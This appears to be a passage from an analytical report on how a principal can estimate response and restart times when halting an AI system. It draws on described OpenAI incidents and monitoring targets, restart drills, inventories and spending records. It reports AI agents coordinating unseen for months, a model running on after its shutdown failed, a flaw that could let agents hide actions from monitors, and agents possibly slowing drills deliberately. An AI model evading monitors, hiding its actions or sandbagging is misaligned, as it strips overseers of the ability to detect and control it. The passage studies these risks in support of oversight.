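OpenAI has also published targets that can be used as parts of a response time. Under the rules it announced in August, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. These times add up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

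In the September 20 incident, monitoring flagged the problem in 15 minutes, well within the target, but the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was about five times as long as the rules allowed after an alert. An automatic shutdown that should have ended the run had failed. A principal should use the total of 2 hours 45 minutes as the response time until a newer system has done better in practice.

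Control Room should help with the kind of failure that happened in September, since OpenAI built it to stop model output even if Control Room goes down. But if everything works, the shutdown takes only about 1 percent of the hour, and people and software use nearly all the rest to determine whether there is a problem.

The targets also leave out the time before the monitoring system detects anything. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face hack, apparently without the company's knowledge. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. If detection takes three months, it hardly matters whether the shutdown takes 35 seconds or an hour. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

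These are also the times for a company stopping a model on its own machines. Outsiders are much slower. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but BNN Bloomberg carried the company's announcement on October 23, so anyone relying on public statements would have learned of the restart 22 days late. The delay did no harm because the restart was authorized, but a regulator with the same source of information and 30 days to respond would have eight days left to decide and act.

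### Timed restart drills

The most direct way to check an estimate is to order a restart and time it. The organization, or an outside team using only what the organization still has, restores the halted system on isolated machines and stops just short of the end point. The advertising firm, for example, could do everything except send a message. If the owners had estimated 48 days and a team was ready in 20, they would know they had missed a substitute.

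A slow drill is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because its result, like the length of a pause, is only an upper limit on breakout time. Managers who want to look harmless can deliberately work slowly, and so can AI agents if they recognize a drill. An outside team with a bonus for beating the estimate has a reason to work fast, although it may lack the insiders' knowledge. The best figure for planning is the shorter of the insiders' and the outside team's times.

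Drills can also make the next restart faster. Staff get practice, engineers repair broken software, and suppliers learn what the organization needs. Such practice may have helped North Korea restart its reprocessing plant so quickly in 2009. The American rehearsals for nuclear testing were meant to have this effect, but a principal who wants capacity to decay would want to avoid it.

AI agents have an advantage over human staff in a drill because the practice they gain can be erased. The principal can copy their memory files, instructions and code before the drill, then restore those copies afterwards and delete everything the drill produced, including any open model the team adapted. Human participants will remember what they did, so they should come from outside the halted organization and not join it later.

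Instead of running a full drill, the owners can sometimes time the critical tasks separately, for example by asking a phone company how soon it could connect a new customer, without signing anything. Timing tasks this way leaves the firm no better prepared, but it will miss delays that appear only when the parts have to work together.

If the principal keeps the drill secret from its own monitoring staff, it can also measure response time. The advertising firm's owners assume they would notice a restart within 14 days. If an outside team switches the system on and nobody notices for 40 days, the response time rises from 30 days to 56, and the margin after canceling the contracts falls from +18 days to −8. Someone senior has to know about the drill and be able to end it at any moment.

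### Inventories and spending records

Outside inventories are less disruptive. The owners ask suppliers and other outside parties what the halted firm still has, instead of asking the firm itself. A cloud provider knows how many chips the firm rents, a phone company knows whether its account is open, and a former employee's new employer knows whether she really works there.

An inventory cannot rule out a hidden copy of the weights, and one copy would cut the advertising firm's breakout time from 93 days to 4 if the other assets were still in place. The phone contracts are easier to verify because someone outside the firm has to honor them. The owners might therefore be better off with a breakout time of 48 days that they can confirm than one of 93 days that depends on the firm's word. They would still need to ask whether the firm has opened an account under another name.

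Spending records reveal capacity that costs money to keep, such as idle chips and salaried staff. They are nearly useless for detecting weights, which cost almost nothing to store, or staff whose salaries managers charge to a permitted project. A monthly bill can also arrive four weeks after a restart, which would use up most of a 30-day response time. Daily usage figures sent directly by the provider are much better because they show a restart while it is happening and do not pass through the firm's accounts.

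### An organization that reports on itself

All these checks get weaker if the halted organization supplies the evidence. In October 2026 the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

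A principal who estimates response time from OpenAI's logs has to assume that the logs are complete, and the review found a way in which they might not have been. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing an outside review, and it may well have fixed everything, but a second visit to test the repairs would be more useful than a longer first report.

The problem is worse in an AI-run organization, where the same agents may do the halted work, keep the activity log and write the board's monthly summary. Even an honest agent can give a misleading count if it includes only the servers on its own list and leaves out a forgotten backup. This is another reason to keep the logs where the agents cannot edit them, and the principal should treat a missing log as an alarm.

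If a check cannot confirm that an asset is gone, the estimate should assume that the organization still has it. Suppose the advertising firm swears that it has deleted its weights and canceled its phone contracts. The phone companies confirm the cancellations, but nobody can confirm the deletion. The owners should then use the estimate that assumes the firm kept its weights, which is 48 days, not 93.
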